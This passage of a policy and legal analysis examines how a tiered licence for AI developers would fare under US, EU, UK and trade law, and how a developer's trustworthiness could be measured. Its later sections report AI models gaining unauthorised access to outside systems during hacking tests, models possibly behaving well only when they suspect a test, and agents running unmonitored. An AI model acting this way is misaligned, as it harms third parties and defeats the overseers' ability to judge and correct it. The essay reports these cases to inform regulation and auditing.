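Three of the six also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to take a step of extraordinary economic or political significance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

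The example passes easily because Congress wrote the tiers into the statute. The tiers would be harder to defend if Congress had only let the regulator "approve or prohibit" releases and the regulator had invented them itself. The regulator would argue that skipping the test for a reliable developer is a milder use of its power. That argument is stronger than the one about tariffs because licensing normally involves deciding how much evidence to demand from an applicant. But in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the regulator could still lose. It would probably lose if it charged distrusted developers a large extra fee.

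### Equal protection

The Fourteenth Amendment requires states to give everyone the equal protection of the laws, and courts read the Fifth Amendment as binding the federal government in much the same way. Ordinary economic rules may treat companies differently if the difference could reasonably serve a legitimate purpose, a test called rational basis review. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting lenses without a prescription but exempted sellers of ready-made glasses, reasoning that a legislature may deal with a problem one step at a time. Later decisions require judges to uphold such a law if they can think of any plausible reason for it, even one the legislature never mentioned.

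The five-year rule would pass, since a clean record might well predict good conduct. Congress wouldn't need evidence that five years works better than three. The test is so easy to meet that it does almost nothing to make a rating reliable. A scheme that sorted developers no better than chance could pass, as long as someone might reasonably have expected it to work.

Judges look more closely at laws that burden particular speakers. TikTok challenged a 2024 law that would shut it out of the American market unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The D.C. Circuit (2024) noted that a rule burdening a single publisher or broadcaster needs more than a minimal rational basis. In 1988 the same court had rejected a rule that targeted one media owner "with the precision of a laser beam". TikTok lost because the government had identified security risks specific to its platform. The Supreme Court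 upheld the law in January 2025, but considered only the free-speech claim. An AI developer might argue that its model's answers are speech, though the law on that question is unsettled. Even if courts agreed, a tier that depends on safety violations would be much easier to justify than one that depends on who owns the company.

### The "class of one"

Most equal protection claims come from members of a group, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000) that a single person (a "class of one") also has a claim if the government intentionally treats them differently from others in a similar situation without a rational basis. Grace Olech and her husband had asked their village to connect their home to the water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot strip of their land for access, although it asked other owners for only 15 feet. After three months it accepted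 15 feet. Olech sued, alleging that officials were angry because she had won an earlier lawsuit against the village, and the Court let her case go ahead.

Justice Breyer worried that this would turn every mistaken zoning decision into a constitutional case. He agreed with the result because Olech had also alleged ill will, which the other justices did not require.

The U.S. Supreme Court limited class-of-one claims in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), in which a state employee claimed that her managers had got rid of her out of malice. It held that public employees cannot bring such claims about how their employers treat them. In Olech's case, a judge could compare the village's demand with a clear standard of 15 feet. But some decisions rest on many subjective judgements about individuals, and treating similar people differently is an accepted result of that discretion.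 The Court gave the example of a police officer on a busy road who can stop only one of many speeding drivers. The driver who gets a ticket cannot complain that the others did not get one, unless the officer chose whom to stop by something like race or sex.

The three-tier statute looks more like Olech's case. If a developer with five clean years and a passed audit stays in the middle tier while a rival with the same record moves up, a judge can see the departure from the rule. If Congress had instead reserved the top tier for developers that the regulator "considers trustworthy", the regulator would cite *Engquist* and argue that such judgements are bound to vary. That argument might fail, because the decision covers only public employment, and the Court contrasted employment with regulation at arm's length, quoting a passage that gives zoning and licensing as examples. Still, vague criteria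 make this particular claim harder to bring, which unfortunately gives anyone drafting a law a reason to use them.

Class-of-one claims rarely succeed. In a case published by FindLaw, a property partnership challenged half a dozen unfavourable decisions by a village, including one to reroute a road away from its land. It lost because it could not show that the decisions had no conceivable rational basis, a burden the appeals court called "a heavy lift".

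### An agency's duty to treat like cases alike

A developer would usually do better under the Administrative Procedure Act. In arbitrary-and-capricious review, judges look at the reasons the agency gave, not at any reason they can imagine. An agency that treats similar cases differently has to point to a relevant difference between them.

*Melody Music v. FCC*, a 1965 licensing decision, shows how this applies to a track record. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) refused to renew a small radio station's licence because its owners had helped rig television quiz shows, but it had renewed the licences of NBC, which broadcast some of those shows. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back because the FCC could perhaps distinguish NBC from the station, but had to explain why the differences mattered to the purposes of the communications statute.

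Suppose two developers each report a dangerous jailbreak ten days late. The regulator calls one delay a serious violation and excuses the other. If the excused developer warned its users immediately, that is a relevant difference, because the users could protect themselves. But if the regulator points only to the companies' different sizes, a court should ask why size is relevant.

Agencies keep some freedom over penalties. In 1973 the Supreme Court let the Agriculture Department suspend a livestock business for false weighing, and held that a lawful penalty isn't invalid merely because other offenders got lighter ones. An agency can also become stricter over time if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons. A developer that wins in court may gain little, because the court will often just tell the agency to explain its decision better, and the agency can then reach the same decision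 again.

### Laws that name a company

The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws in which a legislature punishes particular people without a trial. The British Parliament once used them to sentence named people to death. American courts extend the ban to lesser punishments. The D.C. Circuit has assumed, without deciding, that the ban protects companies.

The leading decision for technology companies is the D.C. Circuit's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018). In 2017, officials worried that Russia could use antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Moscow company, to get into U.S. government computers, with or without the company's help. When a senator asked the heads of six intelligence agencies whether they would install the software on their own computers, all of them said no. Congress then banned every federal agency from using Kaspersky's products.

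The law named Kaspersky, so the case depended on whether the ban was a punishment. Judges ask whether a burden resembles historical punishments such as banishment or exclusion from a profession, whether it reasonably serves some other purpose, and whether legislators meant to punish. The purpose usually matters most. The court saw the ban as a fairly conventional way to remove a security risk. Kaspersky could still sell to customers the ban didn't cover, and the court thought that being branded disloyal hurts a person in ways it can't hurt a corporation. The judges acknowledged that a law is less burdensome if it includes procedural safeguards, expires on a set date, lets the company correct the problem, or imposes conditions instead of a complete bar. Kaspersky objected that its ban had no expiry date and no conditions it could meet, but the court upheld it.

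The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas followed the same reasoning in *Huawei Technologies USA, Inc. v. United States* (2020). Congress had barred agencies from buying certain equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, or contracting with businesses that relied on that equipment. A House committee had earlier decided that Huawei could not "be trusted to be free of foreign state influence", but had not explicitly found any wrongdoing. The judge counted the lack of such a finding in the government's favour.

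He contrasted the Huawei law with a New York law that had punished a company for a single past incident, and that a federal appeals court had struck down in 2002. Consolidated Edison, an electricity company, had kept running a steam generator that it knew was defective, and an outage followed. The state legislature declared that the company had failed to take reasonable care, and barred it from recovering the costs of the outage from its customers.

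Congress is therefore safer naming a company as a future risk than declaring it did something wrong, even though proven misconduct is usually better evidence. The three-tier statute avoids this problem because it names nobody and leaves the regulator and the courts to decide who committed a violation. It can still take past misconduct into account. In 1898 the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred convicted felons from practising medicine, although it had earlier struck down laws that kept former Confederate sympathisers out of the priesthood and the legal profession. A conviction is relevant to whether a person is fit to be a doctor, much as a hidden jailbreak is relevant to whether a developer should be allowed to skip a test.

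The law against TikTok was harsher than those against Kaspersky and Huawei because it could take away all of TikTok's American users. The D.C. Circuit still held that the law was not a punishment, partly because TikTok could return at any time by separating from its owner. TikTok had offered a detailed security agreement, but officials rejected it after more than two years of talks because it ultimately depended on trusting ByteDance. The judges treated that decision as a national security judgement they should respect rather than a factual question for them to settle, which makes it hard for a company in that position to prove that it deserves trust.

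### Decisions by private bodies

The audit in the example could raise a legal problem if a private auditor makes the final decision. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set wages and hours for the whole industry. The Court objected especially because the producers' interests were opposed to those of the smaller companies that would have to follow their decisions.

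A private body can still help an agency if the agency stays in charge, as FINRA helps the SEC. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service, although a private company estimates how much money the fund needs. The FCC, a government agency, appoints the company's board and makes the final decision on its estimates. The three-tier statute should be safe if the auditor reports its findings and the regulator decides whether they are good enough.

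A similar limit in EU law dates from the *Meroni* judgment of 1958. Officials had let private bodies run a scheme that made steel companies pay towards the price of scrap metal. The Court of Justice held that officials could delegate clearly defined tasks under supervision, but not broad discretion over policy. Checking whether a developer encrypts its model weights would be a clearly defined task, whereas deciding how much risk the public should accept would require broad discretion.

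### European Union law

EU law's general rule of equal treatment is more demanding than the American rational-basis test. Authorities need an objective justification to treat comparable situations differently or different situations alike.

In *Arcelor* (C-127/07), decided in 2008, steelmakers challenged the EU's emissions trading system because it covered steel but left out plastics and aluminium. The Court of Justice agreed that the industries were comparable, because all emitted greenhouse gases, and that steelmakers were at a disadvantage. The EU therefore had to justify the difference with objective criteria that served the law's purpose, and show that it was proportionate to that purpose. The Court found that the EU had done so, because the chemical industry had about 34,000 installations, which would have made a new system hard to run, and the aluminium industry emitted far less than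 steel. It also accepted that the EU could start with some industries and review the system later.

The EU judges looked at the figures, whereas an American judge might have stopped after finding any plausible reason for leaving out the other industries. The EU judges still gave legislators wide discretion, so treating companies differently based on a five-year record and an audit would probably be lawful. Closer questioning of companies that haven't signed the EU's AI code would probably be lawful too, if the AI Office does know less about them.

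Proportionality also requires that a measure be suitable for its purpose and no more burdensome than necessary, and that its disadvantages not outweigh its aims. A developer that committed one serious violation, replaced the managers responsible and passed two audits might argue that a full five years in a lower tier is excessive. The regulator could answer that good conduct takes time to prove. The developer's argument would be stronger if the rules counted a report filed one day late as a "serious violation".

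EU institutions also have to give reasons for their decisions, hear a company before taking an individual measure against it, and let it see its file, subject to confidentiality. These duties help a company challenge unequal treatment, because it can't show that a rival was in a comparable position without knowing which factors the institution relied on.

### British law

The British Supreme Court took a different view of equal treatment in *Gallaher* (2018). In 2008, the Office of Fair Trading had offered companies accused of fixing tobacco prices lower fines if they settled. It assured one retailer, TM Retail, that the retailer would also benefit if another company won an appeal. Gallaher, a tobacco company, settled for about £50 million without such an assurance. After other companies won their appeals in 2011, the office repaid TM Retail but refused to repay Gallaher.

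The Court of Appeal thought this was unfair, but the Supreme Court sided with the authority. Lord Carnwath wrote that British administrative law does not recognise equal treatment as a separate principle. Consistency is desirable, but courts can already deal with unjustified inconsistency on the ground of irrationality. A separate principle of equality or fairness would make the law less certain without adding much. The office had a rational explanation for the inconsistency, because its assurance to TM Retail was a mistake and it did not have to repeat the mistake at public expense.

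The difference from EU law may be small when a regulator has no explanation, because unexplained favouritism is usually irrational, but it matters more when the explanation is merely adequate. A developer that stayed in the middle tier while an equally good rival moved up might lose its case in Britain if the regulator had promoted the rival by mistake. Human rights law gives some extra protection against discrimination, but mainly to people or companies with a status that distinguishes them from others.

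Parliament can also pass a law that treats companies unequally. British courts can declare such a law incompatible with human rights, but they cannot strike it down. A British version of the three-tier statute would therefore survive a court challenge, though individual decisions made under it might not.

### Trade law

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules restrict discrimination by nationality. Under the WTO's services agreement, the GATS, a government must generally treat suppliers from one member country no worse than those from another. In industries it has agreed to open, it must also treat suppliers from other member countries no worse than its own. The United States and the EU both made broad promises about computer services in the 1990s, and access to an AI model probably counts as a computer service.

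A rule can break these promises without mentioning nationality if it changes the conditions of competition in favour of domestic companies. Suppose the American regulator counts only conduct in the United States towards the five years. A French developer with ten years of good conduct in Europe would get no credit for them, while its established American rivals might already qualify. The regulator could answer that a new American developer would also start with no credit, and that the GATS doesn't require governments to make up for the natural disadvantages of being foreign. But the regulator would have created this disadvantage itself by ignoring the European record. It could reduce the problem by accepting foreign records that it can check.

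Governments can also invoke a security exception, which lets them take measures they consider necessary for their essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia over the equivalent exception for goods, a WTO panel decided that panels can check whether an emergency exists, and found that one did. In 2022 panels rejected the United States' use of the exception for goods to defend steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States insists that each government judges its own security needs.

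A WTO ruling against the United States has little practical effect. The United States appealed the steel decisions to a WTO appeals body that has had too few members to hear cases since 2019, so those decisions aren't binding. A developer also can't bring a case itself and needs its government to do it. Trade law is therefore more useful as a reason to write nationality-neutral criteria than as a remedy for a company the regulator has already excluded.

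### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose Congress adds that one named developer can never enter the top tier because it hid a break-in. This version is the most likely to be a bill of attainder, since Congress would have declared the company guilty and punished it permanently for one incident, as New York did to Consolidated Edison. The government could reply that the developer may still release models after a test, which is a lighter burden than a ban. Its case would be stronger if the law kept the developer in a lower tier only until it fixed its security.

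The ban on bills of attainder applies to legislatures, so it wouldn't stop an agency from singling the developer out. British law can prevent an agency from doing this. In *Bank Mellat* (2013), the UK Supreme Court quashed a Treasury order that shut one Iranian bank out of Britain's financial markets over Iran's nuclear programme. The Treasury hadn't justified treating that bank differently from other Iranian banks that posed much the same risk, and it had given the bank no chance to respond beforehand.

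A statute that excluded developers for having "publicly undermined confidence in AI regulation" would fail under the First Amendment because it would penalise criticism of the government. A rational basis would not be enough to uphold it. Unlike Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon, a developer would not have to prove retaliation, because the statute itself would state the motive. Under EU law, the criterion would interfere with freedom of expression, and a developer's opinions are hardly an objective measure of its safety.

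Britain has a close precedent. In 1984 Leicester City Council banned a rugby club from a public ground for a year after three of its players joined a tour of South Africa, then under apartheid. The club had not condemned the tour as strongly as the council wanted. In *Wheeler v Leicester City Council* (1985), the House of Lords held that the council could not use its powers to punish a club that had done nothing wrong.

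If a developer lies, for example by reporting that a model passed a test nobody ran, a regulator can still count that against it. The criterion should cover false statements of fact but not criticism.

If the regulator replaces the five-year rule with a secret score and tells developers only their tier, the scheme might still survive the rational-basis test, because a secret score could serve a legitimate purpose. Secrecy also makes a class-of-one claim harder, since a developer can't see the standard or compare itself with a rival.

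The scheme would fail on other legal grounds. A court can't review whether a decision was arbitrary and capricious without the agency's reasons, and federal law generally prevents an agency from using a rule against someone if it should have published the rule but didn't. If the tiers were public, the scheme would probably also violate the *Hesai* ruling.

Secrecy would also breach the EU duty to give reasons. In *Kadi* (2013), the Court of Justice held that the EU could not keep a Saudi businessman's assets frozen on unsubstantiated allegations that he had financed terrorism. Authorities may withhold sensitive evidence from the person concerned, but judges must be able to examine it. Britain has no general duty to give reasons, though its courts often require them when a decision is serious enough. Secrecy is much easier to defend when, as with American bank ratings, a score is kept from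 the public but the company can see and dispute it.

American judges presume that people can challenge an agency's decision in court unless Congress clearly rules it out. If Congress does, a developer might be unable to sue on the ground that the regulator misread the audit, but the Supreme Court is very reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims.

The developer's legal protection also depends on whether it already has the status. Due process protects a licence that the government can withdraw only for cause. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court allowed the state to suspend him before a hearing but required a prompt hearing afterwards. By the same reasoning, the AI regulator could move a dangerous developer to a lower tier immediately but would have to give it a prompt hearing. A new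 applicant has a weaker claim, unless the criteria are so definite that anyone who meets them has a right to the tier.

A hearing can be conducted entirely in writing. In recent cases the D.C. Circuit let the FCC revoke the licences of Chinese-controlled telecoms companies after exchanges of written arguments and evidence. The FCC had relied partly on the companies' lack of candour, so these cases are good support for a tier that a developer can lose by misleading its regulator.

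The EU could not remove judicial review, because its Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees access to a court. In Britain, a clause barring courts from questioning the regulator's decisions would probably not work as written. The Supreme Court decided in *Privacy International* (2019) that such a clause did not prevent judges from correcting a tribunal's legal errors.

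## How an AI developer's trustworthiness could be measured

An American court would probably uphold the three-tier licence even if five clean years didn't help predict what a developer would do next. To make that prediction, a regulator would want more evidence than a count of violations and incidents. It could also look at whether a developer keeps its commitments, how accurate its disclosures are, how good its security and governance are, how it treats internal critics, and what outside auditors find. A company could game all of these measures, though some are much harder to game than others.

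### Violations and incidents

Proven violations are the strongest evidence, because a court or agency has tested them and anyone can look them up. But the laws on frontier AI are so new that hardly any violations have been proven, and a developer can avoid having more proven against it by settling cases without admitting fault.

Incidents are more common, but the company usually holds the logs that would reveal them, so the count depends on how thoroughly it searches them. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, it came across a batch of transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth case, dating from January. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million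 that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A company that searched less would have recorded three incidents, or none. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left Claude connected to the internet, so a regulator would also have to decide whose record they belonged on.

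Outside testers can find incidents that a developer would rather not find. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). The institute published its own report first, so Anthropic could not have concealed the incident. But a developer that never lets government testers examine its models will have no such incidents on its record. A fair count would have to treat that refusal as a bad sign, or the law would have to make testing compulsory.

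### Commitments and disclosures

Public commitments are easy to observe, since anyone can compare last year's policy with this year's. Developers who game this measure usually do so by weakening a promise before they have to keep it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, grades AI companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*. According to the index (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if they approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that voluntary safety commitments were eroding before governments had replaced them. A regulator that counted only broken promises might record nothing against these four companies, so it would do better to also record each weakened promise,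 the reason for the change, and how close the company was to having to act on the promise.

People also disagree about which promises and actions should count. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange between Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, and Dario Amodei. Calvin listed nine things Anthropic had done that fitted badly with its image, including designing its own chips, buying huge amounts of computing power and dropping its unilateral pause commitment. Amodei answered that four of them were ordinary business, defended the weaker pause policy as necessary flexibility, and conceded that the company could have handled three others better. He also listed sacrifices the company had made, such as supporting SB 53 and delaying the release of Mythos. Both lists seem largely accurate, so a regulator that hadn't decided beforehand what counted could choose whichever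 list supported the verdict it already favoured.

The accuracy of a developer's disclosures is probably the most valuable measure, because most of the others rely on what the company reports. Checking it requires access to internal records to compare with the public statements. When METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative answer. The mistake was small, but an outsider with only the published summary could not have caught it.

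A true statement can also mislead. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence reflected its best guess. But few readers would have inferred a number that close to two. A company that chooses its own thresholds and rounding can repeatedly mislead readers this way without writing anything false.

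A regulator can also learn from how a company corrects itself. Anthropic wrote to Congress that its hacking incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later revised this account. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A regulator should count the misleading letter against Anthropic, but less than if an investigator had forced the correction.

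### Security, governance and internal critics

Security is hard for the public to judge, because companies rarely disclose how they protect their models' weights, and publishing the details could help thieves. The Future of Life Institute doesn't try to grade it directly, but a regulator could, by hiring professional hackers to attack a developer without warning and seeing how far they get. Companies could game this test by restricting which systems the hackers may target, so the regulator should set the scope. The advantage of this measure over the others is that a regulator can gather fresh evidence at any time, without waiting for a disaster.

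The most important question about a developer's governance is who can stop a release. Charters and organisation charts are easy to check, but a company can write them without following them. The Future of Life Institute criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives. A regulator with access to minutes could check whether the safety committee has ever delayed a product that the rest of the company wanted to ship. A company could stage a delay or two, but real delays cost money, which makes them stronger evidence than a charter.

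How a developer treats internal critics matters because, as the Ranbaxy case showed, an insider may be the only person who can expose deliberate deception. The evidence includes whistleblowing policies, exit agreements, lawsuits and staff surveys. Written policy is the weakest evidence. The institute considered Meta's policy reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. Such agreements also hide evidence. Until journalists exposed the practice in 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested equity if they criticised the company, so their silence did not show that they were content. A regulator could reduce this problem by voiding such terms and surveying current and former staff itself, while protecting their names.

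### What METR could and could not confirm

An outside audit can test the other evidence if the auditor sees enough. In October 2026, three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer didn't intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report, which few outsiders see, but called their review "relatively lightweight" because they saw nothing beyond it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it removed nothing.

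Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples withheld from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, which is a good reason to want access to unpublished material.

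They could check whether the argument was coherent, but not whether Anthropic had left something out of the report. Even access to every file would not have settled the main doubt. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, the company's records will look reassuring to anyone who reads them.

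Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that Anthropic had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto the risk analysis they published. On 5 November METR published two assessments based on the private report and extensive other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

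The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how little of this the public can check. METR reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. METR could still publish its conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. Giving reviewers more access reduces the worry that a company is hiding something, but they may still not know what the evidence means.

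*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted METR. METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings partly answers the concern about social ties. Only a law could properly address the concern about revocable authority, by giving evaluators powers that developers can't withdraw, like those of bank examiners. Finding independent experts would be difficult even with a law. Two people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, the study of California's frontier AI law, have since joined AI developers, one Anthropic and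 the other OpenAI.

### Levels of audit assurance

"Audited" can mean anything from a week of testing to years of unrestricted inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. Level 1 roughly matches current practice, in which outsiders do limited tests with restricted access, and Level 4 would give "treaty-grade" assurance, according to The Decoder. The paper recommends Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

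An assurance level describes how thorough an audit was, not how well the developer did. A developer could do badly in a Level 3 audit, or pass a Level 1 audit that was too shallow to find its faults. A tiered licence would therefore need to specify both the result and the level. A Level 1 pass might be enough for priority in the queue, while permission to release a model before the government tests it should require something much closer to Level 4. Companies would presumably publicise a pass more prominently than its level.

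It isn't settled who would do the audits. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, runs an institute called AVERI that promotes audits but doesn't plan to sell them. He told Fortune (2026) that existing accounting and testing firms or start-ups could do the work. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI and would benefit from a market in audits. AVERI has also received donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, who may know better than outsiders what an auditor would find.

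### Existing scores and how far they agree

For the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents, and sent nine companies a survey. Seven experts then gave letter grades, each in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged the grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the experts broadly agreed or had the sort of disagreement found among bank examiners. The institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were true.

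| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety framework | Governance | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
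| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the experts more to give credit for, and is itself an indicator. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which measures agreement with a policy at least as much as reliability. These choices are fine for a campaigning organisation that wants to push companies to do better, but a regulator would struggle to defend them in court.

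The other main rating comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit that scores companies' published safety frameworks. Both organisations published ratings in July 2025, and both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second. SaferAI then put Meta third, Google DeepMind fourth and xAI fifth, while the index put Google DeepMind third, xAI fourth and Meta fifth. Both found that no company was doing well, and SaferAI's scores for these five ranged from 35% down to 18%. Their agreement on the top two is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely heavily on what companies publish. The 2026 index also uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade safety frameworks.

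Judging companies by whether they signed the EU's code of practice gives different results from the index. Mistral signed the whole code and came last in the index, while Meta refused to sign and came fourth. Index rankings can also change quickly. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A company's reliability might change that fast, but xAI had also stopped answering the survey, which may have lowered its rank.

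### What ten clean releases prove

Suppose a developer has released ten models without a serious incident. If each release has the same independent chance *r* of causing one, the chance of ten clean releases is (1 − *r*)^10, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 26%. At 95% confidence, the record is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 26% per release. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the developer would need 299 clean releases, since 0.99^*n* first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. At six releases a year, that would take about 50 years.

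A clean record does little to separate good developers from bad ones. Suppose a regulator thinks a developer is equally likely to have problems with 1% or 5% of its releases. A developer with the 1% rate would get through ten releases without a problem about 90% of the time, and one with the 5% rate about 60% of the time. After seeing ten clean releases, the regulator should be only about 60% sure that the developer has the lower rate.

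These figures also assume that the regulator hears about every incident. If it hears about only half, the same ten releases are compatible with a true incident rate of up to about 52%. The figures further assume that the tenth model is no more dangerous than the first, which is unlikely if each is more capable than the last.

### What a pass or a flag proves

A regulator might instead use a test that combines several measures. Suppose that 10% of companies are unreliable, and that the test catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the reliable ones. Out of 1,000 companies, it would give these results:

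| | Unreliable | Reliable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Passed | 20 | 810 | 830 |

Only about 2.4% of the companies that passed are unreliable (20 of 830), compared with 10% of all the companies tested. A flag is a good reason to investigate a company, but a poor reason to punish it because about 53% of the flagged companies are reliable (90 of 170).

Passing one test isn't always enough to justify trusting a company. If wrongly trusting a company is 99 times as harmful as wrongly distrusting one, the regulator needs to be more than 99% sure that the company is reliable, and a pass makes it only 97.6% sure. If the company also passed a second test of the same quality, the regulator would be about 99.5% sure. But this works only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. Two ratings based on the same published documents would tend to pass the same unreliable companies.

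The test would catch fewer unreliable companies over time if they learned what the assessors look for. If it caught only 40% of them, 6.9% of the companies that passed would be unreliable. The regulator might not notice, because only about one of ten frontier developers would be unreliable, and a single company is too few to show whether the test catches 80% or 40%.

### Why banks are easier to rate

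More than 450 American banks failed between 2008 and 2012, which gave regulators many outcomes to check their ratings against. Regulators have no similar record for AI, because there are few frontier developers and the harms that matter most may never have happened before. A developer might also avoid causing harm for years through luck, or cause damage that nobody traces back to its model.

AI models also change faster than banks do. METR's November verdict covered models as they stood on 15 July, almost four months before it appeared. Bank examiners can visit every 12 or 18 months because a bank's loans change slowly. In that time, an AI developer may have trained a much more powerful model, with different safeguards and different staff in charge. Evidence about a company's habits goes out of date more slowly than evidence about a model, which is one of the better arguments for rating companies.

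The hardest problem is that a regulator that counts incidents gives developers a reason not to report them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses several alarming facts that Anthropic volunteered in August, such as a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored, and a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. If each admission had moved Anthropic towards a lower tier, it would probably disclose less in its next report.

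Let *R* be what a company loses by reporting an incident, *C* what it loses if the regulator catches it hiding one, and *q* the chance of being caught. A company that cares only about its own interests will report if *R* is less than *qC*. If the chance of being caught is 10%, *C* must be more than ten times *R* for the company to report. If audits raise the chance to 50%, *C* need only be more than twice *R*.

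Audits and reports of near misses partly answer the pessimistic arithmetic about ten releases. They supply evidence that a count of disasters lacks, so a regulator doesn't have to wait for 299 releases. For example, nine of the UK institute's 43 runs were bad, which puts the rate under those conditions between about 11% and 35%. One more uneventful release of Mythos 5 would teach a regulator little by comparison. Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident only because it was preparing material for an outside reviewer.

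Aviation has used near misses this way since 1976. Pilots and controllers can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly, but not for crimes. A similar system for AI would keep *R* low for honest reports and reserve heavy penalties for concealment.

Near misses are imperfect evidence because the small failures that companies see every week may have different causes from the catastrophe that regulators fear. A developer could eliminate careless hacking in tests and still be unprepared for a model that hides its intentions. METR has begun to collect comparable evidence about that danger. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might escape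 control. Repeating such an assessment every few months, with a legal right of access, could teach a regulator more than a decade of releases without incident would, but it would still depend on companies like xAI taking part.

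## Whether trusted status protects incumbents

A developer founded this year could pass the three-tier licence's audit immediately and still wait five years for the top tier. Five years is a long time in this industry. If a regulator had started counting when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no company could have qualified before November 2027.

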